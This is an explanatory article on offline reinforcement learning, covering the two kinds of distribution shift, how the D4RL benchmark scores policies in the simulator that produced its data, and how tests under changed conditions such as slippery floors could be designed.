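# Testing offline reinforcement learning policies in the simulator that produced their data, and benchmark variants that change the test conditions

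## Offline reinforcement learning and two kinds of distribution shift

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded interactions and gathers no new experience during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, called online, works by trial and error: the program acts, receives a score and adjusts. Trial and error is expensive on a real robot and unacceptable in a hospital. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medical treatment, where a half-trained program could not be allowed to choose therapies, but records of past patients' treatments, including their physicians' choices, already exist. Much of the research uses simulated robots, and researchers usually test the finished program in the same simulator that produced the recordings. The standard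 benchmark, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), pairs each dataset with such a simulator.

A robot trained with offline reinforcement learning may later walk on a different floor, or with a worn motor or a sensor that has slipped out of place. Testing it in the original simulator covers only some of what can then go wrong. The literature uses "distribution shift" for two different things, and distinguishing them shows which problems the test covers.

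### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$ and the learner picks an action $a$. The learner then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that scores the step, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ drawn from the transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that $P$ depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Each episode begins in a state drawn from the start-state distribution $d_0$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. For a simulated walking robot, the state might hold the joint angles and velocities, the actions are motor torques, the physics engine implements $P$, and the reward is mostly forward speed.

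A policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks the actions. Often it has no access to the state itself and works from an observation $o$, such as a set of sensor readings, which an observation function $O(o \mid s)$ produces from the state. The quality of a policy is its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards it collects on average over an episode of $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi; P, O, d_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

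Here $s_0$ comes from $d_0$, each $o_t$ from $O$, each $a_t$ from $\pi$, and each following state from $P$. Most papers shorten the left-hand side to $J(\pi)$, which is fine while the environment stays the same but omits the arguments that matter when it changes.

### Learning from recordings

An offline learner receives only a dataset of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. The policy, controller or person whose actions the dataset records is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, and the learner may not know what it was. As in online reinforcement learning, the goal is a policy that achieves the highest possible $J$ when it runs after training.

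The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. It can fail in a way that ordinary supervised learning does not, because a single wrong action can take the robot into a state unlike any recorded one. The low error rate no longer holds there, and the mistakes can continue until the episode ends. Levine and colleagues restate a bound for the favourable case in which every recorded action is optimal. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best general guarantee on its expected number of mistakes in an episode of $H$ steps is $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. If the learner can also collect the states that its own policy visits, with correct actions for them, the guarantee improves to $C + H\epsilon$. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000,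 $H\epsilon$ is 1 and $H^2\epsilon$ is 1,000, so the offline bound allows a mistake at every step.

A good behavioural clone performs about as well as the behaviour policy. To do better, a learner has to act differently, which takes it to different states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats how closely to match the data as the critical design decision for offline algorithms, on a continuum from behavioural cloning to reinforcement learning proper.

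### Overestimation and pessimism

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows how badly a standard method can do on recorded data. The researchers trained two agents with the same algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first agent controlled the robot and stored its experience, and the second learned from that same experience without ever controlling the robot. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. When the researchers trained an agent only on a million transitions from an expert, it soon switched from the expert's actions to others that it had wrongly rated higher, and it failed to learn the task.

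The cause lies in how such methods estimate value. They learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, by moving it towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The maximum ranges over all actions, including those that nobody took at $s'$. $Q$ is extrapolated for these, and is too high for some and too low for others. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum selects the overestimates, and later updates carry them back into the estimates for earlier states. An online learner would correct the error by trying the overrated action and getting a poor reward, but an offline learner never tries it, so the error remains. The standard remedy is pessimism about states and actions that the data cover poorly. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, sort pessimistic methods into two overlapping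 families: those that keep the policy away from these states and actions, and those that subtract a penalty from their values. The penalty they analyse is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign reversed.

More data of the same sort does not necessarily help. Levine and colleagues reproduce training runs on another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, in which the return rises and then falls sharply, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall. But when the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random, ordinary methods can work very well without pessimism, because no action is missing from the recordings. Which actions the data contain seems to matter more than the number of transitions.

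### What changes in each kind of shift

Policy-induced shift occurs when the learned policy reaches states and actions that are rare in the data, although the environment is the same. For example, a dataset might record a hand-written controller walking a simulated two-legged robot slowly across a dry, level floor. From these recordings, an offline learner infers that longer strides earn more reward. When the learned policy takes longer strides, the robot leans further forward than it ever did in the recordings. The floor, motors and sensors are unchanged, but replacing the controller's policy $\pi_\beta$ with the learned policy $\pi$ has changed which states the robot visits.

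Environment shift occurs when the test environment differs from the nominal environment, which is the simulator with the settings it had when the recordings were made. Suppose the policy stays the same but the floor is now wet. With the same lean and the same push, the foot slides where it used to grip. $P$ has become a different function, $P'$, and this would happen even if the policy were an exact copy of $\pi_\beta$.

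| What differs from the recordings | Argument of $J$ that changes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| The policy takes longer strides | $\pi_\beta$ becomes $\pi$ | Policy-induced |
| The floor is wet | $P$ | Environment |
| The motors deliver less torque than the policy commands | $P$, since the same command now leads to a different next state | Environment |
| The tilt sensor is two degrees off | $O$ | Environment |
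| The episode begins in a crouch | $d_0$ | Environment |

Layouts are a borderline case, because moving a wall changes $P$ if the state describes only the robot's own body, but changes $d_0$ if the state also includes the wall's position. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, count the configuration of the scene under the initial state. They also list changes to the reward, which would give the robot a different task, and to the implementation of the policy, such as lower numerical precision on the robot's hardware.

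Researchers use the term "distributional shift" differently. Wibowo and colleagues reserve it for cases where part of the process that generates the interaction has changed. They exclude the gap between a dataset and a learned policy, which they regard as a consequence of learning. Levine and colleagues use the term for that gap. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts both under one heading but names them as separate sources. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses the term "off-dynamics" reinforcement learning for the special case in which only the dynamics differ. A claim that a method "handles distribution shift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which argument of $J$ its developers changed.

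An observer can't always distinguish the two kinds of shift by looking only at the states. A slip on the wet floor also throws the robot into a lean that no recording contains. Just before the slip, though, the robot is upright, moving at its usual speed and about to take an ordinary step. Both the state and the action are common in the data, and only the outcome is new.

With $O$ and $d_0$ fixed and left out of the notation, the difference between the return in the recordings and the return on the wet floor splits into two parts:

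$$J(\pi; P') - J(\pi_\beta; P) = \underbrace{J(\pi; P) - J(\pi_\beta; P)}_{\text{effect of the new policy}} + \underbrace{J(\pi; P') - J(\pi; P)}_{\text{effect of the wet floor}}$$

A test in the nominal environment measures the effect of the new policy but not the effect of a change in the environment, such as a wet floor.

### What people expect from pessimism

Researchers often expect pessimism to do more than correct value estimates. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle and says it is meant to keep policies "safe and robust under limited support", that is, where data are sparse. Readers could naturally take this to mean that conservative policies will be cautious in unfamiliar situations generally.

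In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealised agent that keeps a set of possible models of the world, large enough to hold, say, 95% of its belief, and follows the policy with the best worst-case return among them. Under an assumption about the class of models, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. But this agent keeps updating its beliefs while it acts, and it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. A policy trained offline can usually do neither, because it is a fixed function that returns some action for every observation, however strange. Cohen and Hutter also note that, if the environment can change, seeing a mentor take an action in some state does not show that the action is still safe there.

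There are two further reasons for doubt. The first is that, as Levine and colleagues observe, methods that learn values directly from recorded transitions never evaluate the policy or the value function during training at a state outside the dataset. These methods apply pessimism to unrecorded actions at recorded states. At a lean angle that no recording contains, the policy's behavior depends on how the network extrapolates, and it may or may not be cautious.

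The other kind of shift concerns familiar states with new outcomes, like the ordinary step onto the wet floor. A penalty for poor coverage is small there because the data cover that step very well. Jin and colleagues prove their guarantee under an assumption they call compliance, which requires the rewards and next states in the dataset to follow the same decision process in which the policy will have to perform. The behaviour policy's actions may be arbitrary or even adversarial, but $P$ must stay the same. Blanchet and colleagues write that earlier offline work in general "implicitly" requires data from the real environment. According to *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022), the penalty term from standard offline learning no longer applies once the environment may differ. The "double pessimism" of Blanchet and colleagues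 adds a worst case over perturbed environments to the worst case over estimation errors. It needs data that cover the states to which those perturbed environments lead.

Pessimistic policies may still do well on wet floors if training keeps them close to a slow, careful gait, which probably leaves more time to recover from a slip. That benefit would come from the behaviour policy, though, and the same training on recordings of a sprint would keep the policy close to a sprint.

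It is still an open empirical question whether pessimistic training makes a policy cautious in unfamiliar situations. A test in the nominal environment examines this only for unfamiliar states that the policy causes, such as the deep lean of a long stride. It does not cover changes to the environment or the robot, such as a wet floor, a weak motor or a crooked sensor.

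## How D4RL scores a policy, and why it uses the simulator that made the data

D4RL contains more than 40 tasks in seven families, ranging from simulated robots to city driving. Each task pairs a dataset with the simulator that produced it, and D4RL tests policies in that simulator, with its conditions unchanged.

### From recording to return

The "medium" dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a typical example. Fu and colleagues trained a policy with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, and stopped early, while the policy was still mediocre. They ran this policy in the simulator and stored a million transitions. The "random" dataset holds a million transitions from an untrained network. The "medium-replay" dataset holds every transition the online learner had collected by the time it reached the medium level, about 200,000 on Hopper. The "medium-expert" dataset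 holds two million transitions, half from mediocre behaviour and half from expert behaviour.

The offline algorithm receives one of these files and nothing else. In the comparison published with the benchmark, Fu and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500,000 gradient steps with each of three random seeds. They ran the resulting policies in the simulator, added up the rewards in each episode and averaged the totals.

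The D4RL software makes the nominal environment the default for testing. According to Fu and colleagues' README, a call such as `gym.make('maze2d-umaze-v1')` creates the simulated environment, and `env.get_dataset()` then fetches its recordings. Anyone who wants a different test environment has to build it separately.

D4RL computes the score from the undiscounted total reward, so a reward at step 900 counts as much as one at step 1. In the notation of the previous section, this total is $J$ with $\gamma = 1$. Most algorithms still train with a discount factor below 1, so they optimise a slightly different quantity from the one researchers use to compare them.

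### The normalised score

Raw returns are hard to compare across robots, because a good return on Hopper is about 3,000 and a good return on HalfCheetah about 12,000. D4RL therefore rescales the average return $G$ with two reference values:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{G - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{expert}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

$G_{\text{random}}$ is the average return over 100 episodes of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. $G_{\text{expert}}$ is the average return of a reference expert for that task.

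For Hopper, the expert reference is 3,234.3, the return of an SAC agent that trained online. The random reference is about −20. The code stores both numbers in a file called `d4rl/infos.py`, and a reader can also recover the random reference from the published results. Fu and colleagues report that behavioural cloning on the medium dataset earned a raw return of 923.5 and a normalised score of 29.0, and solving the formula for $G_{\text{random}}$ gives −20.3. A policy with a return of 1,600 then scores

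$$100 \times \frac{1600 - (-20)}{3234 - (-20)} = 100 \times \frac{1620}{3254} \approx 49.8$$

A score of 50 means that the policy's gain in reward over a random agent is half the expert's gain. The score does not show how the policy earned that reward. An episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls over, so one policy might reach a total reward of 1,600 by hopping slowly until time runs out, and another by hopping fast and falling halfway through the episode.

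Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. Behavioural cloning on Hopper's medium-expert data achieved a return of 3,621, which is a score of 111.9. In the simplest maze task, one pessimistic algorithm scored −16, worse than random actions. One point equals about 33 units of return on Hopper and about 124 on HalfCheetah.

The performance that earns a score of 100 also differs between task families. For the locomotion robots, it is that of the SAC agent. For Maze2D and Flow, it is that of the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and for Adroit, that of a policy that started from human demonstrations and improved through online training. For AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and CARLA, Fu and colleagues used an estimate of the highest possible score. A 60 on AntMaze therefore doesn't mean the same as a 60 on Hopper, and an average across families combines scores measured against different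 standards.

These references are all returns in the nominal environment. With half the gravity, the same expert and random agent would get different returns.

### What stays the same in each task family

D4RL uses the same simulator physics throughout, both to record data and to test policies. Who or what produced the data varies, and in some families the goal or the starting place also varies.

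| Family | Source of the recordings | Same in recording and test | Different at test, apart from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d) | Policies from online training, at various stages | Robot, physics, observations, reward, start states | Nothing |
| Maze2D | A path planner with a simple controller | Ball, walls, physics | The goal |
| AntMaze | The same planner, steering a trained walking policy | Robot, walls, physics | The goal and often the starting place |
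| Adroit | People, policies that imitate them, trained experts | Simulated hand, objects, physics | Nothing in the physics; people produced some of the data |
| FrankaKitchen | Demonstrations of many kitchen chores | Robot arm, kitchen, physics | Which set of chores counts as success |
| Flow | A scripted driving rule, or random accelerations | Roads, traffic dynamics | Nothing in the simulator |
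| CARLA | Scripted drivers | Roads, car, camera images | In the town task, the route |

The **Gym-MuJoCo** tasks are named after the software library and physics engine they use. In these tasks, only the policy changes between recording the data and testing. Researchers had used these tasks before D4RL, and Fu and colleagues included them partly so that new results could be compared with old ones.

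Maze2D is a navigation task in which the learner pushes a ball through a maze. During recording, a planner picks a random goal, a controller steers the ball there along a series of waypoints, and the planner picks another goal. During the test, the ball has to reach one fixed goal. The recordings may not contain a complete path from the test's start to its goal, but they contain the pieces of one. If one recorded path runs from A to B and another from B to C, a good offline learner should combine them to get from A to C, which Fu and colleagues call "stitching".

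**AntMaze** replaces the ball with a four-legged robot that has eight joints to control. The policy issues 20 commands per simulated second, according to *Ant Maze*, documentation from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains D4RL's environments. A million transitions therefore amount to about 14 hours of walking. D4RL has three kinds of AntMaze data. In the basic version, the robot always starts in one place and heads for one goal. In the "diverse" datasets, the starts and goals are random. In the "play" datasets, Fu and colleagues picked the starts and goals by hand and did not always include the goal used in testing.

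A new starting place changes $d_0$, so some AntMaze tasks contain a small environment shift. Fu and colleagues plotted the recorded paths and found that they cover most of the maze thoroughly, so the robot probably starts the test somewhere it has walked before, and the walls are the same. The hard part is joining pieces of the recorded paths into a full route. On the medium-sized maze with "play" data, none of the ten methods in Fu and colleagues' first comparison scored above zero.

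**Adroit** is a simulated hand with 24 joints that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. The human demonstrations come from motion capture, according to a blog post by Fu and colleagues, and there are only 25 per task. A person may respond to cues that the policy's observations lack, which makes the recorded actions harder to imitate or evaluate. The policy is still tested on the same simulated hand, with the simulator's physics, rather than on a real robot.

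**FrankaKitchen** has a robot arm in a simulated kitchen with a microwave, a kettle, cabinets and lights. The task is to reach a particular arrangement, such as the microwave open and the kettle on the right burner. The "complete" dataset shows the whole sequence in order. No recording in the "mixed" dataset completes it, so the learner has to assemble it from parts. Tucker and Levine (2020) write in *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that people gave these demonstrations through a virtual-reality interface, but the D4RL paper's dataset list gives their source as a policy.

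**Flow** and **CARLA** are driving simulators. In Flow, the learner controls automated cars on a ring road or at a motorway merge to keep traffic moving smoothly. The "human" data come from the intelligent driver model, a formula for how people follow the car ahead. In CARLA, the learner drives from small camera images. In the town task, the recorded driver turns at random at each junction, but the learner is tested on reaching a destination, so this task also requires stitching.

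### Changing the reward but not the physics

Researchers can also make the test harder by requiring behaviour that nobody was trying to produce when they recorded the data. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) introduces two such tasks, along with an offline algorithm of the same name. The algorithm learns a model of the transition function $P$ from the recordings and trains the policy inside this model. It subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model's prediction of the next state is uncertain. This pessimism covers unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

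For both tasks, Yu and colleagues trained an SAC agent to run forward and kept all of its experience from a million steps. They then went through the recordings and replaced the reward of every transition. The first task, halfcheetah-jump, rewards a two-legged running robot for height:

$$r_{\text{jump}} = \min\{v_x, 3\} - 0.1\lVert a \rVert^2 + 15\,(z - z_0)$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $a$ is the action, $z$ is the height of the body and $z_0$ is its height at the start. The paper prints the speed term as a maximum, but it should be a minimum, because the text gives 3 as the highest speed. The last term, which the original reward lacked, means that lifting the body by 0.2 units adds as much reward as running at full speed.

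The other task, ant-angle, rewards the four-legged robot for running at 30 degrees to its original direction:

$$r_{\text{angle}} = v_x \cos 30^\circ + v_y \sin 30^\circ - \text{control cost}$$

Relabelling is legitimate because a transition $(s, a, s')$ records what the physics did, which does not depend on the reward in use at the time. Yu and colleagues train the algorithm on the new rewards and test it on the same rewards in a simulator with unchanged physics, so $P$ and $O$ stay the same. Relabelling does increase the distance between the recorded states and the states that a good policy needs to reach.

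On halfcheetah-jump, the best recorded episode earned 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO averaged 4,017, while the best algorithm that learns values without a model averaged 1,070. Without its penalty, MOPO averaged −981 and its results varied wildly between seeds, so here the penalty helped the policy go beyond the data safely. The gain on ant-angle was much smaller. MOPO averaged 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and 2,333 for BRAC-v, a model-free algorithm that penalises departures from the behaviour policy. This may be because a robot that runs straight ahead already earns 87% of what its speed would earn at the rewarded angle.

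Yu and colleagues then increased the angle. At 45 degrees, MOPO averaged a return of 2,571, below the best recorded episode. At 60 degrees it did about as well as the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees its return was negative. They conclude that MOPO fails when the new task requires reaching states completely outside the data.

The MOPO paper calls all of this "out-of-distribution generalization". Readers could easily take that phrase to include a heavier robot or a slippery floor, but the paper tests neither. The guarantee it proves for an idealised version of MOPO also concerns the return in the environment that generated the data.

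### Why the test is in simulation

Learned policies would be harder to test if a benchmark used recordings from real cars or hospitals instead. The dataset does not contain the outcomes of a policy's new actions, so someone would have to run the policy or estimate what would have happened.

Most researchers cannot test a policy on the real system. Fu and colleagues point out, for example, that few laboratories have the resources to test an algorithm on a real vehicle. Even when a laboratory does, researchers elsewhere cannot use its car as a benchmark. Fu and colleagues wanted tasks on which "any researcher around the world" could test a method efficiently.

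The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from the recordings alone. One common form reweights the recorded episodes. If the new policy would have been more likely than the behaviour policy to take the recorded actions, the episode counts for more. The weight is a product over all steps:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Over 1,000 steps, this product can become very large or very small. A ratio of 1.01 at every step gives a weight of about 21,000, while a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. A few episodes can then determine the whole estimate. For human demonstrations and some scripted controllers, the ratio's denominator is also unknown, and Fu and colleagues note that it may be difficult to estimate. They judged off-policy evaluation too unreliable for a benchmark, citing a 2017 competition by the advertising company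 Criteo that relied on it, and settled on simulation "as a compromise".

These are good reasons to test in a simulator, but they don't justify leaving its settings unchanged, since a setting such as gravity is easy to change in a simulator. The settings stay the same because of how Fu and colleagues, like most of the field, define the problem. The data come from one Markov decision process, and the aim is to get the highest return in that same process, so there is no other environment to test in.

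They did want to vary the data. Most earlier benchmarks recorded the training runs of an online algorithm. Tucker and Levine call this artificial, because offline learning is meant for situations in which nobody can train online. Real recordings come from people, scripted controllers and systems that were doing something else, and they can mislead a learner in ways that a training run does not. The blog post by Fu and colleagues has a medical example in which doctors give a medicine only to very sick patients, most of whom die, and send mildly sick patients home, where nearly all of them live. A naive algorithm could learn that the medicine kills, because the records contain no very sick patients who went without it.

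Fu and colleagues name environment stochasticity as a gap in D4RL, meaning that the same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes. Adding it would make the benchmark more realistic but would not by itself test environment shift. If the floor is slippery on one step in ten in both the recordings and the test, $P$ is random but unchanged, and the learner has had a chance to see the slips. The environment shifts only if the slips become more frequent after recording ends. Fu and colleagues also regard their results on human demonstrations as inconclusive because the datasets are so small, and they hope offline learning will move to real domains such as medical records, where reliable evaluation is harder. Tucker and Levine expected the tasks to need replacing as algorithms improved, and later benchmarks, including D5RL and OGBench, offer new ones.

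### What the fixed simulator controls for

The design suits the study of policy-induced shift because it holds the environment constant and varies the dataset and the algorithm. When two algorithms trained on the same data get different scores, the difference must come from what they learned or from chance.

The results on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, show how useful this is. On the medium dataset, SAC trained on the recordings without any pessimism scored 0.9, behavioural cloning scored 6.6 and BRAC-v scored 81.1. With only three seeds the exact figures are uncertain, but an 80-point gap between methods given the same recordings and the same test is unlikely to be chance, and it is good evidence that staying near the data can help on this task. On Hopper's medium-expert data the order reverses, with cloning scoring 111.9 and BRAC-v 0.8. Because the test used the same robot as the recordings,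 BRAC-v's failure must come from the learning. If the test had also changed the robot's weight, the low score could instead have meant that BRAC-v had learned a gait that the extra weight upset.

For the same reason, the scores are not evidence of how a policy would perform in a changed environment. The two imaginary Hopper policies from earlier both score 50, but one is slow and steady while the other is fast and prone to falling. With a weaker motor, the slow one might keep nearly all of its score while the fast one falls at once. Or the slow one might depend on precisely timed pushes that the weaker motor can't deliver. The nominal score is compatible with either outcome. Policies with higher nominal scores may also tend to hold up better when conditions change, but D4RL can't establish this because it doesn't test them under changed conditions.

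This matters partly because Fu and colleagues hope D4RL will drive progress on real-world problems. Using a D4RL score to predict how a policy will perform on a real robot requires a further assumption about environment shift, and that assumption has to be tested separately.

### Simulator versions

The control also depends on the simulator being the same, and software updates can change it. The developers of robomimic, a software library for robot learning, reran four offline algorithms on D4RL's locomotion tasks. Their results agreed with published ones except for a few on HalfCheetah. They suspect, but did not confirm, that the cause is their version of mujoco-py, the Python interface to the physics engine. They used version 2.1.2.14, while the earlier work used 1.5. If they are right, they accidentally ran a small environment-shift test, since the data was recorded under one version of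 the physics and the policies were tested under another.

The datasets also have versions. In 2020 (the README dates the entry "2-12-2020"), Fu and colleagues released new locomotion datasets, labeled v2, which corrected a problem with Hopper's performance. Hopper scores on older data and on v2 data measure different things, even for the same algorithm.

The Farama Foundation has since moved the environments into its own libraries, with bug fixes and a newer interface to the physics engine. It planned to re-record all the datasets in the revised environments and publish them in a collection called Minari, so that the data would again match the simulator used for testing. According to the Minari page for the datasets of Fu and colleagues, not all of them are the same as the originals, although they were produced following the same principles. A score from Minari is therefore a valid nominal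 score for Minari's simulator, but a difference between it and a 2020 score may not be due to the algorithm alone.

Minari makes it easier to find out which environment a test used. For the smallest AntMaze dataset, the Farama Foundation publishes the settings of the environment that produced the recordings, including a grid that marks each wall, the goal and the starting cell. A separate entry describes the evaluation environment, so the format already allows a test to use different settings from the recording.

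## Deciding what a test under changed conditions should show

A policy's nominal score might seem a reasonable guide to its score in a slightly different test environment. A standard result called the simulation lemma bounds the difference between the two scores. Researchers mostly use it to judge how much to trust a learned model of an environment, but it applies equally to a nominal simulator and a changed one.

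### How far the return can move

The lemma measures the change by total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to any set of next states. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If the reward function is the same in both environments and its values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then, with no time limit on the episode,

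$$|J(\pi;P') - J(\pi;P)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Some papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), use a distance twice as large, so they have an extra 2 in the denominator.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $99\,R_{\max}$. The highest possible return is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) = 100\,R_{\max}$. So even if the change affects only one outcome in 100 at each step, the bound still allows a loss of 99% of the highest possible return.

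This overstates the danger. The standard bound lets the two distributions over states drift apart by another $\epsilon$ at every step, so that after $t$ steps they differ by $t\epsilon$. Adding up $\gamma^t \cdot t\epsilon R_{\max}$ over all steps gives the formula above. But after 100 steps $t\epsilon$ reaches 1, and two distributions can't differ by more than that. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of it, and the bound becomes

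$$R_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}\right]$$

For the same numbers this is about $49.7\,R_{\max}$, or half the possible return. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound holds in general, using an example with two states. In the nominal environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives the full reward. In the changed one, it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. Hopper is similar, because the agent gets no further reward after it falls over.

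For simulated robots, the bound is even weaker. The physics engine computes a single next state for each state and action, and a small change in gravity moves that next state slightly. The total-variation distance between two different points is 1, however close, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and even the tighter bound allows a loss of 99 out of 100.

Changed test conditions can alter the ranking of policies as well as their scores. If a 1% change can move each policy's return by 49.7 points out of 100, the bound guarantees the order of two policies only when their nominal returns differ by more than about 99 points. Most real changes probably reduce returns by much less than the worst case, but the nominal score doesn't show which ones.

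### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The fast route gives a reward of 10 and crosses five cells along the edge of a platform. The safe route gives a reward of 9 and stays away from the edge. No cell is slippery in the recordings or in the benchmark, so a policy that takes the fast route gets the higher score.

Now suppose that in the changed environment the robot slips off each edge cell with probability $p$, which ends the episode without any reward. The safe route is still worth 9, and the fast route is worth

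$$10\,(1-p)^5$$

At $p = 0.01$ the fast route is worth 9.51 and is still better. The ranking reverses near $p = 0.021$, and at $p = 0.05$ the fast route is worth only 7.74. The total-variation distance at each edge cell is $p$, so a change of about 2% in five cells is enough to reverse the ranking.

More recordings from the nominal environment would not prevent this. If a thousand recorded crossings of an edge cell include no slips, we can be 95% confident that the slip probability there is below about 0.3%, but only in the nominal environment. Pessimism would also give little protection, because the data cover these cells as thoroughly as they cover the ordinary step onto the wet floor.

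### The objection that the data contain no slips

An offline algorithm receives the same recordings whether the later test has $p = 0$ or $p = 0.05$, so it can't learn from them to take the fast route in the first case and the safe route in the second. A critic could therefore object that the test measures the assumptions that the developers built into the algorithm, plus some luck, rather than learning.

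*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of this objection. In its example, the agent starts in a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, and in the nominal environment it always stays there. The changed environment can push it into a bad state, where the reward is 0. One of two actions there gives a better chance of getting back, but the agent can't learn which one in the nominal environment. Lu and colleagues show that the agent's total shortfall, measured by worst-case return, grows in proportion to the number of training episodes. More practice in the nominal environment therefore doesn't help, even though this agent, unlike an offline learner, can explore it freely.

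The proof no longer applies, and the problem becomes solvable, if the data also cover the bad state, or if the bad state is worth nothing whatever the agent does, since there is then nothing to learn about it. The platform example fits the second case, because a robot that has slipped off has no decisions left to make. The learner lacks only the locations where slips can happen and their probability. If the designer supplies these, for example as "up to 5% in the edge cells", the learner can work out from nominal recordings that the safe route has the better worst case.

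The information has to be specific, though, because a general instruction to be robust could make the robot take the more dangerous route. Suppose the fast route consists only of its five edge cells and the safe route has ten cells. An algorithm that assumes a 5% chance of slipping in every cell would value the safe route at $9 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 5.4$ and choose the fast one.

The objection also applies to the nominal test, though less strongly. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that a dataset usually fits many possible environments, which agree on the recorded states and actions and differ elsewhere. A D4RL score therefore depends partly on built-in assumptions about unrecorded actions. The objection is weaker here because broader recordings could settle what those actions do, whereas no amount of nominal data can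 settle what $p$ will be under changed conditions.

### Why the assumptions are still worth testing

The best reply to the critic is that a deployed policy depends on the same assumptions. If the robot will work on a wet platform, its owner needs to know which route it will take, regardless of whether the data or a quirk of the algorithm determined that choice.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give evidence for this from supervised learning. They trained models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, but their results differed on "stress tests", which probe behaviour that ordinary test data don't check. This happened in every application they examined, including medical imaging and language processing.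 A developer who relied on the ordinary test would have had no basis for choosing between the models. The study did not include reinforcement learning, but the same problem would have arisen with the two routes if both had given a reward of 10, because the nominal test could not have separated them.

D'Amour and colleagues tie each stress test to a "contract", an explicit, falsifiable statement of how the model should behave. For the robot, a contract might be that it reaches its goal on at least 90% of trips when the edge cells slip 5% of the time. The fast route fails this contract because it succeeds on only 77% of trips.

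This reply justifies running the test, but a good result doesn't prove that the algorithm has learned to handle slips. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that good performance outside the training distribution may be accidental. An algorithm that prefers long routes for some unrelated reason would do well on the slippery platform but badly if the change were an obstacle on the safe route. Training with several seeds can show whether a good result came from one lucky run, and testing a second kind of change can show whether it came from a bias that happened to suit the first. Developers' descriptions of their methods are not a good substitute for these checks. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the shift a method is said to address does not reliably predict where it performs well.

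The test also has to resemble the deployment in a way its designer can defend. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that generalising to new environments is impossible without further assumptions about how they relate to the old ones, and that benchmarks and methods often leave these assumptions unstated. For the platform, the designer might assume that rain makes the edges slippery but doesn't move the walls, which someone who knows the site can check.

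### Three designs and the claims they support

| Design | What the learner receives | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot shifted test | Nominal recordings | This policy works under the tested change |
| Test over a range declared in advance | Nominal recordings, and possibly a description of the range | The policy's worst or average return over the range reaches a stated level |
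| Target-data test | Nominal recordings and a little data from the changed environment | The nominal recordings reduce the need for new data |

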